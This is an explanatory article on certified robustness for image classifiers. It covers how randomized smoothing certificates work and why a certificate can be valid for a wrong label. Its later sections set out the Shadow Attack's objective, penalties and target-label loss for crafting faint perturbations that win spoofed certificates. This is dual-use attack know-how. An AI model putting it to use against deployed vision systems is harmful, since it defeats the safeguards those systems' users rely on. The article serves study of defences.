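# Shadow attacks and spoofed robustness certificates on wrong labels

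## What does a robustness certificate promise, and about which input?

A certified classifier is a program, usually built around a neural network, that labels an image and, when it can, attaches a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no small change to the image would alter the label. Researchers built certified classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network mislabels them. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed that an attacker can make a certified classifier mislabel an image and issue a strong certificate for the wrong label, which they called a "spoofed" certificate. The proof is still sound, because it covers only whether small changes to the image the classifier received would alter its label, not whether that label is correct.

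### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image could change a network's prediction to almost any label, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a famous example. GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled a panda a gibbon after each input value was changed by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

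They explained that much of what a network does is multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by εmn. Each shift is tiny, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and all the shifts push the sum the same way. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that bigger models have not made the problem go away, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* appeared as recently as February 2026.

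Some notation helps from here on. The clean input is x, the attacker's perturbation is δ, and the attacked input is x' = x + δ. To call δ "small" one needs a norm, a rule for turning a whole list of pixel changes into one number. Two norms matter here:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit of ε in ℓ∞ lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It lets the attacker spend a fixed budget on a few big changes or many little ones.

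Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a sense of scale for the ℓ2 norm. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. By the same arithmetic, moving every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by a single level comes to an ℓ2 length of about 1.5. Nobody would notice that change, and yet it is three times the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues reported their headline result. (So a long perturbation in ℓ2 need not be a visible one.)

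All of this assumes some limit on the attacker. An unrestricted attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes the changes they assume an attacker can make and what the attacker wants and knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises defenders to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Researchers usually require δ to have length at most ε in some chosen norm, assuming that such a small change doesn't alter the true class.

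Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but defended it because it is precise enough for principled work. They also set a rule that bears on all the later work by Ghiasi and colleagues. If the designers of a defence claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack outside that limit does not break the defence, though it may be important research and may show that the system is of little practical use.

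### Tested defences and proved ones

An empirical defence is one that has survived the attacks tried on it. The main example is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network still misread an attacked digit, its average confidence was 81.4%.

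Surviving known attacks shows little about whether a defence will survive the next one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that they failed, some even against an attacker who did not know the method was in use. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described a field in which stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defences. They noted that researchers got past 13 more defences in one later round.

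Certified defences were supposed to end this cycle by proving robustness instead of testing against a list of attacks. Mangal and colleagues set out the standard definitions. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at x if every input within distance ε of x receives the same label as x, that is, F(x') = F(x) whenever ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. A certifier is sound if it never approves an input where this fails. A sound certifier may still refuse to approve a robust input because it could not find a proof, and most practical certifiers are conservative in this way. The definition of local robustness compares the classifier's outputs only with each other, not with the true label of x.

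### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing was the first certified defence that worked on large images. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one by majority vote. This smoothed classifier gives an input x the label that the base classifier is most likely to give x with random Gaussian noise added. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of this noise, which the designer fixes in advance.

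Nobody can compute those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their certification procedure runs as follows, with the settings they used for most experiments:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label. (Reusing the first batch would bias the count in the candidate's favour.)
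3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives the candidate label under noise. The method allows a 0.1% chance that p is too high.
4. If p is one half or less, abstain. If p exceeds one half, return the candidate label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, half of a bell curve lies below 0, and 90% lies below 1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 noisy copies receive the label "panda". Allowing for sampling error lowers p to 0.9, so R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The smoothed classifier will assign the label "panda" to every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.64 from the one submitted. If p were 0.6, the radius would be only 0.13, and if p were 0.99, it would be 1.16.

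The proof behind the formula considers the worst case. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all base classifiers that give the candidate label to a share p of the original cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That classifier still gives the label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves "panda" with at least 75% of the vote. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to one half, and the guarantee stops. They also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since for any longer δ some base classifier with the same vote on the original cloud gives a different majority label on the shifted one.

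The argument scales because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, but it does require the base classifier to cope with noise. More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. With 100,000 noisy copies, the sample supports a radius of only about 4σ, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label.

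A smoothed classifier abstains when no label has a provable majority. This happens near a boundary between labels, where noisy copies of the image get different labels. Cohen and colleagues also described a faster procedure that predicts a label without certifying it. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 noisy copies each, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force abstentions by pushing an image towards a boundary, but a strong certificate requires an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same label.

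The spoofed certificates that Ghiasi and colleagues described state a correct radius for a wrong label. This problem is separate from two common complaints about randomized smoothing, which are that it is slow and that unlucky sampling can produce a false certificate. Certifying a single ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. *LipNeXt* (2026) treats the chance of a false certificate as disqualifying for security-critical uses, even at the usual rate of below 0.1%. Bound propagation avoids sampling by pushing intervals or linear bounds through a network to get a proof, but it does not solve the spoofing problem, because its certificates make the same kind of statement, usually in the ℓ∞ norm.

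### The centre of the ball

Cohen and colleagues' procedure guarantees that if it returns a label and a radius R for an input x, then (with 99.9% confidence) the smoothed classifier gives that label everywhere within R of x. The procedure takes in the base classifier, the image, the noise level, the two sample sizes and the permitted error rate. It has no access to the true label or to any earlier version of the image. If the input is an altered image x', the certificate covers a ball around x', for whichever label won the vote there.

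This rarely causes trouble in a research paper, because the researcher already knows the missing facts. A test-set evaluation runs the procedure on clean images with known true labels, and counts an image as a success only if the predicted label is correct and the radius is at least r. Cohen and colleagues' figure of 49% on ImageNet was measured this way at r = 0.5. For about half the test images, the ball is centered on the clean image and has the correct label, and an attacker who starts from that image and moves less than 0.5 cannot leave the ball.

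Mangal and colleagues generalized this by showing that the share of inputs a classifier labels both correctly and certifiably is a lower bound on its accuracy against any norm-bounded attack. The result assumes that inputs of different true classes lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label does not change within ε of a natural input. Both assumptions seem fair for small ε.

A deployed system, by contrast, receives an image from somebody else, with no true label and no clean original for comparison. It can still compute a certificate, but the ball is centered on the received image, which may already be x'. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that the literature blurs this difference. Papers commonly describe the certified radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. That description is right only if someone already knows the true class,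 as researchers running a test set do. Otherwise, the radius bounds the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, and that label might be the correct one.

### Certificates as attack detectors

Researchers nonetheless proposed certificates for this setting early on. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) presents a method that draws a simple outer boundary around all the outputs a network could produce when an attacker changes each pixel by up to ε. If no point inside that boundary corresponds to a different label, the method certifies the label. According to the abstract, the approach is "guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples" among previously unseen examples, though it also flags some non-adversarial ones. Ten detectors had just failed together, so a detector with a proof must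 have looked very attractive.

The body of the paper contains two versions of the guarantee. One uses the true label and certifies that no attack within ε of a given example can succeed, which suits a test set. For new inputs, Wong and Kolter replaced the true label with the predicted one, so that an input is flagged if the certificate fails and accepted if it holds. Suppose the certificate holds at an input that an attacker made by moving an original, which the network labels correctly, by no more than ε. The original then lies inside the certified region, so the network gives both the same label. Since that label is correct for the original, the attack has failed.

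The rate of false alarms depended on the task. For handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter's figures imply that at most 5.82% of clean test images would fail the check. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was around 40%, even with a smaller ε of 0.01.

In that argument, the guarantee depends on the network being right about the original input and the attacker staying within ε in the ℓ∞ norm. Wong and Kolter stated both conditions in the formal result and conceded in passing that a network could still predict the wrong class for an input that passes. In their conclusion, they named attacks that ignore norm bounds altogether, including specially made glasses that fool face recognition and plain rotations of an image. The assumption is easily lost when the formal result is shortened for an abstract. The short form was still in use in 2023, when Mangal and colleagues proved a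 theorem concluding that an input that passes certification "is not an adversarial example". The norm bound on the attacker appears in the middle of the proof.

Ghiasi and colleagues studied the case this assumption leaves out, in which an attacker moves the image further than the certificate reaches without making the change look suspicious. Their attack succeeds if the attacked image looks like the natural original, the certified classifier gives it a wrong label, and the classifier issues a strong (large-radius) certificate for that label. Earlier attacks had aimed at the first two conditions, but as far as Ghiasi and colleagues knew, none had tried to manipulate the certificate.

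## Why can a certificate be valid when the label is wrong?

A robustness certificate shows only that a classifier gives nearby images the same label, so it can be valid even when that label is wrong. Proving the label correct would require access to the true answer while the system is running. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of neural networks designed for certification, "no current paradigm comes close" to that.

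Ghiasi and colleagues called a spoofed certificate "still technically correct". It is less obvious why a true guarantee helps a defender so little, and when it does protect them.

### Three distances

Once an attacker has moved a clean input x to x', three distances matter:

- The distance from x' to the nearest input with a different label from x'. The certified radius R is a lower bound on this distance.
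- The distance from x' back to x, which is the length of the perturbation δ.
- The distance from x to the nearest input with a different label from x. Only a certificate computed at the clean input, with its own radius r, would bound this one.

Suppose all images lie along a line. The classifier labels everything up to position 1 "panda", everything from 1 to 3 "gibbon", and everything beyond 3 "koala". An attacker moves a clean photograph of a panda from 0 to 2.5. The attacked image is 0.5 from the nearest input with another label, at the koala boundary, and 2.5 from the clean photograph. The clean photograph is 1 from its nearest boundary. A perfect certifier run on the attacked image returns "gibbon" with a radius of 0.5.

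Now suppose the image at 2.5 is an untouched photograph of a gibbon. The certifier receives the same input and returns the same label with the same radius, but this time the label is right. Shifting the panda boundary from 1 to 0.2 would make the clean panda far more fragile, but the certificate at 2.5 would still have a radius of 0.5. R depends only on the classifier and x', so it constrains only the first of the three distances.

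### When the certificate does protect

A certificate is useful against an attack when the defender knows that the attacker's perturbation δ is smaller than the certified radius R. Wong and Kolter's detector relies on this condition. If ‖δ‖ < R, the clean input x lies inside the certified ball around the attacked input x', so the attack did not change the label (F(x) = F(x')).

When Mangal and colleagues concluded that a certified input is not an adversarial example, they meant only that the classifier gives it the same label as the original input. If the classifier mislabeled the original, it gives the certified input the same wrong label. This is a limitation for smoothed classifiers because Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model with σ = 0.25 fails on about a third of clean photographs.

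The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker can move the input by R or more. In the example on the line, the attacker moved the image by 2.5 and the certified radius was only 0.5, so the clean panda was outside the certified ball. If the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, the guarantee is still true but of no practical use, because the defender can't check whether the input moved by less than R without the clean image.

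A larger R rules out more attackers. A certificate with radius 2 rules out a label change by any attacker limited to perturbations smaller than 2, which is useful if another part of the system enforces that limit. Without such a limit, a large R is only weak evidence against a label change, because the attacker chooses x' and so influences R.

### The price of a spoofed certificate

The attacker needs a large enough perturbation to spoof a certificate. Suppose the classifier would certify the clean input x with the correct label and radius r, and it certifies x' with a wrong label and radius R. The two certified balls cannot overlap, because any input in both would need two labels. If the centres were less than r + R apart, some point on the line between them would lie in both balls. So the perturbation must be at least r + R long.

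This argument works for any certification method and norm, as long as both certificates use the same ones. With randomized smoothing, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so the bound holds with at least 99.8% confidence. Ghiasi and colleagues noted that spoofing takes a perturbation larger than the spoofed certificate's radius, and the bound adds the clean image's radius to that. In the example that opens their paper, a smoothed classifier certified a clean ImageNet photograph with a radius of 0.13 and a mislabelled, altered version with a radius of 0.24. The alteration must therefore have had an ℓ2 length of at least 0.37.

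No tighter bound holds for all classifiers. Cohen and colleagues showed that when the base classifier has a single flat boundary, the smoothing radius is exactly the distance to that boundary. An attacker who moves straight across it travels a distance r to reach the boundary and R beyond it, for a total of exactly r + R.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had already proved the case of equal radii in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). If a classifier is robust out to ε at two inputs and labels them differently, the inputs lie more than 2ε apart. They built networks that abstain in a strip between any two labels. Their method bounds how fast each of the network's scores can change as the input moves, and the network answers only if, by that bound, no input change of a chosen size could erase the top score's lead. When that size is ε/2, any two inputs that receive different answers are more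 than ε apart. They hoped that a well-trained network would abstain only on inputs unlike natural data, but their definition doesn't require it to abstain on such inputs, so an attacker can look for an input far from natural images where the network still answers with a large lead.

An attacker who wants a stronger certificate needs a larger perturbation. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack "confident" if the certificate at the attacked input has any radius above zero. The paper requires this because an image right on the boundary would have a radius of zero, which would probably prompt somebody to inspect it. By the r + R bound, a barely confident attack might require a perturbation only slightly larger than r. After that, each extra unit of certified radius requires at least one more unit of perturbation.

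A certificate check can protect an input against perturbations twice as large as the certificate covers. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considered a system that accepts a label only if no input within ε/2 has a different one. Suppose the classifier is correct and robust out to ε/2 at the clean input, and an attacker moves that input by up to ε. If the attacked version passed the check with a wrong label, the point halfway between the two inputs would lie within ε/2 of both, so it would need both the right label and the wrong one, which is impossible.

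Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. For those images, no attack shorter than 1.0 can produce a wrong label that also has a radius of 0.5 or more. If the system requires a radius of 2.0 instead, the protection extends to attacks shorter than 4.0, but only for 19% of images. Tramèr pointed out that such a system rejects every clean input that fails the check, so its accuracy on clean inputs falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. With the stricter rule, the system would label 19% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 57% for the same smoothed classifier without the rule.

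### A sharper bound for randomized smoothing

For smoothed classifiers, the attacker usually has to move the image further than r + R. That bound covers the worst case, in which all the misclassified noisy copies of the clean image already get the attacker's target label. If 90% of the copies are classified as "panda", the worst case is that the other 10% are all classified as "gibbon". In practice, many labels may share that 10%, in which case the attacker has to raise the share of "gibbon" from a much lower starting point.

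*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit on how quickly the probability that the base classifier assigns any given label to a noisy copy of the input can change as the input moves. When Φ⁻¹ is used to convert this probability into a number of standard deviations, the converted value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance.

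The proof first bounds how fast the probability can rise when the input moves in a given direction. That rate depends on how far the noise has pushed the copies with the chosen label in that direction. For a given probability, the rate is highest when those copies are the ones pushed furthest, so that a flat boundary separates them from the rest. The rate then equals the height of the bell curve at the boundary divided by σ. Converting the probability with Φ⁻¹ divides the rate by the same height, which leaves 1/σ. Cohen and colleagues' proof also has a flat boundary as its worst case, and they noted that their radius formula follows from the newer result.

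Let q be the probability of the attacker's label at the clean input. At the attacked input the same label must reach a probability high enough for a radius of R, which means a converted value of at least R/σ. The value started at Φ⁻¹(q) and rises by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so

‖δ‖ ≥ R − σΦ⁻¹(q).

Φ⁻¹(q) is negative whenever q is below one half, so the second term increases the required perturbation. The bound is always at least r + R, because q cannot exceed one minus the correct label's share of the vote.

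With σ = 0.5, a clean image with r = 0.64, and a spoofed certificate with R = 0.65, the first bound requires a perturbation of at least 1.29. The sharper bound requires at least 1.81 if the wrong label had a probability of 0.01 at the clean image, and about 2.20 if the probability was 0.001. These bounds come from the two formulas, and only the 0.65 comes from a published experiment. It is the average spoofed radius that Ghiasi and colleagues reported at this noise level on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

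The conversion with Φ⁻¹ makes a big difference to the minimum distance. Salman and colleagues also proved a simpler limit on the unconverted probability, which can change by at most about 0.8/σ per unit of distance. In the example with q = 0.01, that limit gives a minimum distance of only 0.56. The figure is this low because the limit allows the probability to rise at the maximum rate the whole way, whereas even for the worst-case classifier it changes slowly near 0 and 1.

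Neither bound helps a defender recognise a spoofed certificate, because r and q both belong to the clean image, which the defender doesn't have. The bounds are only minimums, so an attack of that length may not exist. A long perturbation may also be hard to see. For example, an ℓ2 length of 1.81, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 photograph, changes each colour value by little more than one brightness level.

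### A classifier that certifies everything

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues stated as a general theorem that a certificate of a given size at an input may belong to a correct or an incorrect label. The certificate's existence therefore "does not intrinsically provide any information" about whether somebody has attacked the input.

Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. Randomized smoothing can use it as a base classifier because Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any function, including a random one. The radius formula then gives every image a certificate with a radius of about 0.67σ, or 0.34 when σ is 0.5. These certificates are all valid, and they even understate the robustness, since the label never changes at any distance. On a test set with ten equally common classes, the classifier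 would be right 10% of the time.

Nobody would deploy this classifier, because testing it on images with known labels would show that its certified accuracy is at most 10%. But a user who sees only one image and its certificate cannot run that test.

A constant classifier proves the theorem, which requires only one case in which a valid certificate accompanies a wrong label. It is a poor guide to how often spoofing succeeds against a trained network with good accuracy, which only experiments can settle. The theorem is also compatible with a statistical link between attacks and certificates. Attacked inputs might tend to have smaller radii because they lie close to decision boundaries, a possibility that Cullen and colleagues accepted but called a heuristic without theoretical backing. An attacker who aims for a large radius can reverse this pattern, as in Ghiasi and colleagues' opening example,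 where the altered photograph had a larger radius than the original.

Mangal and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this one, because it assumes an attacker who cannot move the input beyond the certified radius. The position paper accepts that the label stays constant against such an attacker. The disagreement is over whether it is safe to assume this limit for a deployed system.

### The nearest other label may also be wrong

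An attacked input's certificate does not generally give the distance to the true class, although Cullen and colleagues wrote in the same paper that "the certification is the distance to the true class". On the line of pandas, gibbons and koalas, the attacked panda is at 2.5 and has the label "gibbon". Its certificate has a radius of 0.5 because "koala" begins 0.5 away. The region with the correct label, "panda", is 1.5 away in the other direction.

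A weaker version of the remark is true. Any input with the correct label has a different label from the attacked input, so it must be at least R away, which makes R a lower bound on the distance to the true class. R equals that distance only if the nearest other label is the true one and the certificate is exact. The first condition always holds with two classes, but it may not with ImageNet's thousand. The second often fails because certificates are usually conservative.

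In the introduction to the position paper, Cullen and colleagues give a more accurate list: a certificate may measure the distance from a clean input to an adversarial one, from an adversarial input to a clean one, or from one adversarial class to another. In the last case, someone who tried to undo an attack by moving the image across the nearest boundary would get another wrong label, such as "koala" for the attacked panda.

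### Spoofed certificates and false ones

A false certificate, unlike a spoofed one, guarantees a constant label within a radius where the label actually changes. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) produced false certificates by exploiting how computers round numbers. When a proof assumes exact arithmetic, rounding can cause a program to report a radius that is slightly too large. Jin and colleagues searched for inputs within the reported radius that changed the label. In the easier of their two settings, they succeeded more than 50% of the time against random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time against a neural network that reads handwritten digits.

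Programming mistakes can have the same effect. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports one in the code that Leino and colleagues had released. The program certified any input for which the network's scores were all equal, even though the slightest change to such an input can break the tie and change the label. An attacker who knows the network's weights can search for an input that makes every score zero. Tobler et al. confirmed that this search works on three standard image datasets and that the program would certify the resulting inputs at any radius.

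Better engineering can fix both faults. Programmers can account for rounding, and Tobler et al. wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. Neither fix would stop a spoofed certificate. The classifier really is locally robust at the attacked input, so even a certifier with a flawless proof of local robustness would issue one.

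## How does the Shadow Attack build its perturbation?

The Shadow Attack, Ghiasi and colleagues' method of spoofing certificates, builds on an older attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It replaces PGD's limit on the perturbation's length with penalties on features of the perturbation that people are likely to notice.

### From a hard limit to three penalties

PGD is the usual test for a defence against small perturbations, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. The attacker needs a copy of the network, including its weights θ, and a loss L, which is a number that rises as the network gives the true label less probability. PGD then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

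max L(θ, x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The search goes in small steps:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how quickly.
3. Move the image a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the perturbation is now over the limit, project it back. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, a value that has moved by 0.04 returns to 0.03. With an ℓ2 limit, the whole perturbation shrinks in proportion until its length is ε.
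5. Repeat from step 2.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It argued from the results that a network robust to PGD should be robust to every gradient-based attack. But that argument applies only to attacks inside the chosen ball, and an attacker usually has to leave the ball to spoof a certificate.

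A norm measures only the amount of change, so PGD doesn't favor a soft shadow over harsh speckle of the same norm. This hardly matters with a small ε, because people can't see either one. But if an attacker ran PGD with a much larger ε, the result could be speckle that people easily notice.

Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, a survey, separate attacks that put the perturbation's size in a constraint from attacks that make it part of the goal. PGD uses a constraint. Ghiasi and colleagues put the perturbation's appearance into the goal:

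max L(θ, x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ).

C measures the average change in each colour channel, TV is the total variation, and Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. The three λs are weights that the attacker chooses. The attack has no ε bound and no projection step, so a perturbation can be arbitrarily large if the gain in loss outweighs the penalties.

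In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) objected that this flexibility forces the search to trade attack strength against appearance, which can make short perturbations hard to find, and their own attack returned to a hard limit.

### What each penalty measures

Total variation is the easiest of the three to see in an example. Take a row of four pixels in a single colour channel, and add up the absolute differences between neighbouring changes:

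| Change to the four pixels | ℓ2 length | Mean absolute change | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All three patterns have the same norm, so a norm limit doesn't distinguish between them. The first brightens the whole row, the second brightens one half and darkens the other, with one edge between them, and the third is speckle. In a row of 224 pixels, the speckle would have a total variation of 44.6, while the pattern with one edge would still have only 0.2. The penalty is therefore much larger for fine noise than for a few broad patches of light and dark.

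For a full image, Ghiasi and colleagues used the anisotropic form of total variation, which measures horizontal and vertical differences separately and adds them, and then squared it. A flat pattern still incurs no penalty.

That leaves an obvious loophole. Adding 0.5 to every pixel has a total variation of 0, just like adding 0.1, although it would wash out the picture. The first penalty, C, closes the loophole. It takes the mean absolute change in each of the three channels, squares the three means and adds them up:

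C(δ) = Avg(|δ_R|)² + Avg(|δ_G|)² + Avg(|δ_B|)².

C is 0.03 if all three channels rise by 0.1 everywhere, and 0.75 if they rise by 0.5. The formula is stricter than Ghiasi and colleagues' description of C as limiting the change in each channel's mean. The speckled row doesn't change the mean brightness, but its mean absolute change is 0.1, so C penalises it as much as the flat row.

C has a blind spot too. Because it uses absolute values, it can't distinguish a brighter picture from a tinted one. Raising red and green by 0.1 and lowering blue by 0.1 gives the same C as raising all three, but it turns the picture yellowish. The third penalty compares the channels pair by pair:

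Dissim(δ) = ‖δ_R − δ_B‖ + ‖δ_R − δ_G‖ + ‖δ_B − δ_G‖.

For one pixel, the yellowish change scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the plain brightening scores 0. (In the experiments on randomized smoothing, Ghiasi and colleagues squared the differences before combining them, which still leaves a grey change at 0.)

The attack can apply this last penalty in two ways. In the three-channel version, the perturbation has separate values for red, green and blue, and Dissim penalizes differences between them. The one-channel version adds the same value to all three channels of a pixel, so Dissim is always 0 and the perturbation is grey. For a 224-by-224 photograph, this reduces the number of values to optimize from 150,528 to 50,176. The one-channel version spoofed certificates nearly as well as the three-channel version.

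A smooth grey perturbation makes some areas lighter and others darker without changing their hue much, which is presumably how the attack got its name. Ghiasi and colleagues classed it as a semantic perturbation, a change that may be numerically large but leaves an image's meaning intact. Earlier semantic attacks rotated images or shifted their colours. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, for example, changed an image's colour saturation while keeping its brightness value fixed. The Shadow Attack has far more freedom because it can choose which areas to lighten or darken.

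### How a long perturbation can be faint

If all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour photograph change by the same amount c, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is c times the square root of 150,528, or about 388c. A perturbation of length 13 then changes each value by about 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 9 of the 255 brightness levels.

A perturbation length of 13 is realistic. When Vo and colleagues ran the Shadow Attack on ImageNet, the two perturbations they displayed had lengths of 13.28 and 12.94. The spoofed certificates had radii of 1.14 and 1.23, so each perturbation was more than ten times as long as its certificate's radius.

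The same length would be easy to see on a smaller picture. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and have only 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 13 would move each value by about 60 levels. Shorter perturbations can be enough on CIFAR-10, though. The minimum length of 1.81 worked out earlier for a CIFAR-10 classifier comes to about 8 levels per value.

Real perturbations aren't perfectly even. If a perturbation of length 13 covers only a quarter of the photograph, the values in that quarter change by about 17 levels each. The pattern also affects whether anybody notices. A change of nine levels looks like grain when it is speckled, but could pass for a slightly different exposure when it is shaded gradually.

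Ghiasi and colleagues judged their perturbations to be often less perceptible than the usual norm-bounded ones. They based this on example images, including a black swan that the smoothed classifier labelled a hook, and did not test it on viewers. The objective doesn't guarantee that changes will be hard to see either, because each penalty only roughly approximates human vision and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalties for a visible change.

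### Getting a whole neighbourhood to agree

An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the image crosses into a region with a wrong label. An attack on randomized smoothing has to push the image further into that region to get a large certified radius, which requires nearly all noisy copies of the image to receive the same wrong label.

Ghiasi and colleagues therefore changed the loss as well as the limit. They pick a wrong label ȳ and use cross-entropy towards it, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to ȳ. This is 4.6 when the probability is 0.01, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 0.01 when it is 0.99. They add the same perturbation to many copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise, and average the cross-entropy over all of them. The attack then looks for

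max −L(θ, x + δ ‖ ȳ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ),

where L is now that average. The minus sign in front of L is there because the attacker wants this loss to be low. Shafahi had earlier used a similar method to make universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images. Here the different images are noisy copies of one picture.

A low average loss implies a large certified radius, even though the radius does not appear in this objective. The network classifies a noisy copy as something other than the wrong label ȳ only if it gives ȳ a probability of one half or less, and each such copy adds at least 0.69 to the sum. If the average loss is 0.1, at least 86% of the copies must therefore be classified as ȳ. By the radius formula, with σ = 0.5 and ignoring sampling error, the radius is then at least 0.53. With an average loss of 0.01, it is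 at least 1.09.

Earlier work gave some reason to doubt that this loss would work. Salman and colleagues had warned against averaging the cross-entropy over noisy copies when attacking a smoothed classifier. They recommended averaging the probabilities first and then taking the logarithm, because this attacks the smoothed classifier itself. An attacker who averages the logarithms is instead searching for an example that fools the base classifier despite the noise. Salman and colleagues also noted that Cohen and colleagues had tried the averaged cross-entropy and found it ineffective.

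For spoofing, though, the attacker wants an example that survives the noise. Suppose there are four noisy copies. With one perturbation, the wrong label's probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. With another, its probability is 0.6 on every copy. Minimizing Salman and colleagues' version of the loss would select the first perturbation, with a loss of 0.39 against 0.51. Minimizing the averaged cross-entropy would select the second, with 0.51 against 1.23, because the copy at 0.01 adds a large loss to the first. The second perturbation is better for a certificate because it wins all four votes, while the first wins only three.

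Cohen and colleagues' earlier attack probably also failed because it raised the loss for the true label, which has no upper limit. A few copies that the network gets wildly wrong can then dominate the average while most copies keep the right label. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack instead lowers the loss for a wrong label, which cannot fall below 0 for any copy. Once the network firmly assigns that label to a copy, lowering the copy's loss further gains little, so the search is driven mostly by the copies that don't yet have the label.

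### Choosing the wrong label

The attacks in the paper are untargeted, meaning the attacker will accept any wrong label. But the loss is defined for a particular target label, and the best one isn't obvious in advance, so Ghiasi and colleagues ran the search once for each wrong label and kept the perturbation with the highest score.

On CIFAR-10 this takes nine searches per image. On ImageNet it would take 999, which they considered too much computation, so they tried only ten labels, every hundredth class from 100 to 1,000. This selection ignores which labels are easiest to reach. For example, an image of a macaw might need less alteration to pass for another parrot than for any of those ten classes. Their ImageNet results may therefore understate what an attacker with more computing power could do.

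### Settings and cost

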